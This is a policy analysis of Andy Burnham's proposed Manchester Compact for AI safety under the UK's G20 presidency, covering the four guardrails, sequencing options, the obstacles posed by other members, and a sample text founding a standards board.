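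Turobov sees this as evidence that the G20 has deliberately protected its work on AI from other rivalries. He is right that the three powers have long accepted AI as a proper subject for the forum, so Burnham does not have to persuade them of that. But polite wording is weak evidence of cooperation, because members will leave their disputes out of a text that all of them must approve. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and both governments still went on approving friendly paragraphs about AI. None of the measures Turobov describes requires a company to test a model.

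The emphasis has also changed quickly from one host to the next. In Johannesburg in November 2025, leaders called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI and wanted to help countries left out of the digital economy, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Ten months later, under American chairmanship, ministers adopted the Carolina Principles, which stress AI adoption and caution about new rules. If Manchester produced only another declaration, a later host could change the emphasis again by 2029.

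### What Burnham has proposed

In his September address to the UN, *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) promised to put AI "at the heart" of the British G20 presidency. He wanted common standards that would give governments "the transparency and access" they need to prepare for dangers, and he said elected governments must make the fundamental decisions about the technology. He presented the United Kingdom as an honest broker, close to the United States, tied to the European Union and able to work with China and India.

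On 30 November he gave more detail to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He called for a Manchester Compact based on four guardrails. These are still broad aims, and each leaves something important to negotiate. The table gives 10 Downing Street's description of each guardrail and an example of what a standard would have to specify.

| Guardrail | A question the standard would have to answer |
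|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | How quickly must a company be able to stop an AI agent, and who tests this? |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Which incidents count, and how long does a company have? |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, and can they examine a foreign company's model? |
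| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Does this restrict open-weight models, which criminals can download too? |

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a great deal more work, according to enikos.gr. Politico's sources said Burnham and his team had worked on them over the weekend before the Monday hearing. A senior official replied that Burnham does not make big interventions without thinking deeply about them. Both accounts may be true, since he could have thought about the problem for months and still written the principles in two days.

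AISI is supposed to fill in some of the detail with proposed standards, which Downing Street promised before the Miami summit. The institute had not published them when IBTimes UK reported on the hearing, and it has until 14 December to do so. Andrew Strait, who worked on society's resilience to AI at AISI until August, told Politico that complete standards would take years. A short paper on test methods would still give the sherpas something to negotiate at their first meeting.

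Burnham has proposed a compact and a set of standards. Neither his UN speech nor Downing Street's account of his evidence includes a plan for a new organisation. He came closest in the speech, when he welcomed initiatives "like that proposed by Norway", but he did not repeat Norway and Finland's request that UN members consider an institution. He may go further soon. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he plans to outline his ideas in Florida and describes the government's aim as a regulatory coalition of the willing.

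His own example suggests that a compact would need a body to monitor it. He praised the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis but left out the Financial Stability Board, which uses peer reviews to check whether governments have kept their promises. Without a similar body, nobody would be responsible for checking in 2029 whether China or the United Kingdom had carried out the Manchester Compact.

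### Standards first, or a body first

Politico reported that some people in the British government have a two-stage plan. Governments would begin with technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

This order would let companies start following a standard before any government passed a law, and Washington would find a voluntary text easier to accept. The companies also seem willing to take part. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the Buckingham Palace launch of AI principles sponsored by King Charles, The National reported. Under the principles, developers and the businesses that use their systems are jointly responsible for foreseeable harm, though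 the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

Once companies have promised to follow a standard, governments might claim success and stop at this first stage, as the G7 did after the Hiroshima code. The G7 leaders of 1989 avoided this by setting up a group to write the standards, and Burnham would probably do better to copy them. Sherpas cannot write a test for biological weapons themselves, so a group of experts will have to, and that group could become the start of a permanent body.

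The timetable is a problem whichever comes first. Burnham told the MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, according to Politico. Reuters reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published by The Straits Times, that he also acknowledged the world could not wait for the summit before acting. In a letter he quoted at the hearing, AISI warned that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

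Burnham could seek some agreements before the Manchester summit. Ministers adopted the Carolina Principles three months before the leaders were due to endorse them, and British ministers could similarly seek agreement on incident reporting in the spring of 2027. If an accident made the subject urgent, Burnham could call an emergency summit by video, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020. He might then get the body set up within months if a draft was ready.

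### What stands in the way

The need for consensus is the largest obstacle, because Trump has rejected any global scheme to control AI and can block a text in person. The Miami summit is unlikely to help the United Kingdom much. Politico expected the war in Ukraine to dominate the summit, with no separate session on technology, so British officials plan to promote the four guardrails in private conversations. The leaders are also due to endorse the Carolina Principles in Miami, so Burnham would begin his presidency just after approving a text that the White House will quote against him.

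The Principles leave room for what Burnham wants. They allow voluntary cooperation between countries, which is all a body would need to write tests and collect incident reports. A board that withdrew certificates and closed markets would be much harder to reconcile with them. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham told reporters he would assure Trump of a "measured approach" to AI and did not want to be a "doom-monger". This stance may keep Washington in the talks, although it fits poorly with his warning that the world is near a tipping point.

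A narrow first task could appeal to Trump more than a general one. In September 2025 he told the UN that the United States would pioneer an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the UN could play a constructive role in such projects, according to Digital Watch. A British sherpa could present common tests for biological risk as a complement to that offer.

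The United States did not attend the Johannesburg summit, partly because of its quarrel with South Africa's government, and refused to join the declaration. Argentina also refused to endorse it, as its foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, said at the summit. The summit adopted it anyway, so Burnham could in principle found a body despite similar objections. But an AI safety body would lose most of its value without American companies. Their absence hardly mattered in Johannesburg because the declaration required little of them. An American boycott of Manchester seems less likely, since the American and British governments are close allies and Burnham has announced a joint AI defence partnership.

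China would be more likely to object to the body's leadership than to the body itself. It has its own organisation in Shanghai and wants the UN to be the main channel, so it might ask why London should run another one. Burnham could offer to report the body's work to the UN and to alternate its chair between rich and emerging countries. India, which can also block a text, like the other two, would want something for its own researchers and regulators.

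The British government has difficulties of its own. A Labour MP called its approach chaotic and told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what London wanted from the G20. The United Kingdom also has no dedicated law on AI, and it will put an international agreement before domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home. Waiting avoids writing a law that the compact would soon make obsolete. But American and Chinese negotiators are sure to notice that Burnham is asking other governments to impose standards on their companies that he could not yet impose on his own.

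He could fix part of this with a short bill requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents, which would give him something to show the other members by the autumn. His government already plans to make essential services report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, so officials would not have to invent the procedure.

### What Manchester would have to agree

For a body to exist in 2028, the leaders would need to agree on very little text. The passage might read like this, with an invented name:

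> We establish a Frontier AI Standards Board, open to all G20 members. It will develop common methods for testing frontier AI and for reporting serious incidents. Members will apply these methods through their own laws and regulators. The United Kingdom will provide a temporary secretariat and pay for it until the end of 2029. The Board will hold its first meeting by March 2028, agree on a common incident report by September, and report to leaders at their next summit.

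This would settle the mandate, the secretariat, the funding and the first task. It would also give the next summit a reason to discuss the board, so South Korea would have to deliberately drop it. The board could write its own charter in its first year, as the Financial Stability Board did. Inspections, capability thresholds and penalties could wait, because including any one of them would probably lead the United States or China to withhold consent.

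Two details would be worth insisting on. Each member should name one authority to represent it, preferably a regulator with legal power over AI companies, because a board of diplomats could approve an incident form that no company ever had to fill in. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reported that campaigners complained about the absence of the United Kingdom's competition and data protection regulators from the 2023 Bletchley summit. The staff should also be free to publish which members use the common methods without their permission. That would be the board's only means of pressure, and a government that wanted to join without changing anything would try to remove it.

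If the United States refused even this, Burnham could still launch the board with the governments that wanted it and keep a seat open for the United States. Canada and France waited about nine months after their 2019 summit for the United States to join the partnership on AI. A board launched this way could meet in 2028 and start work on the incident form, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have no duty in the United States to use the form.
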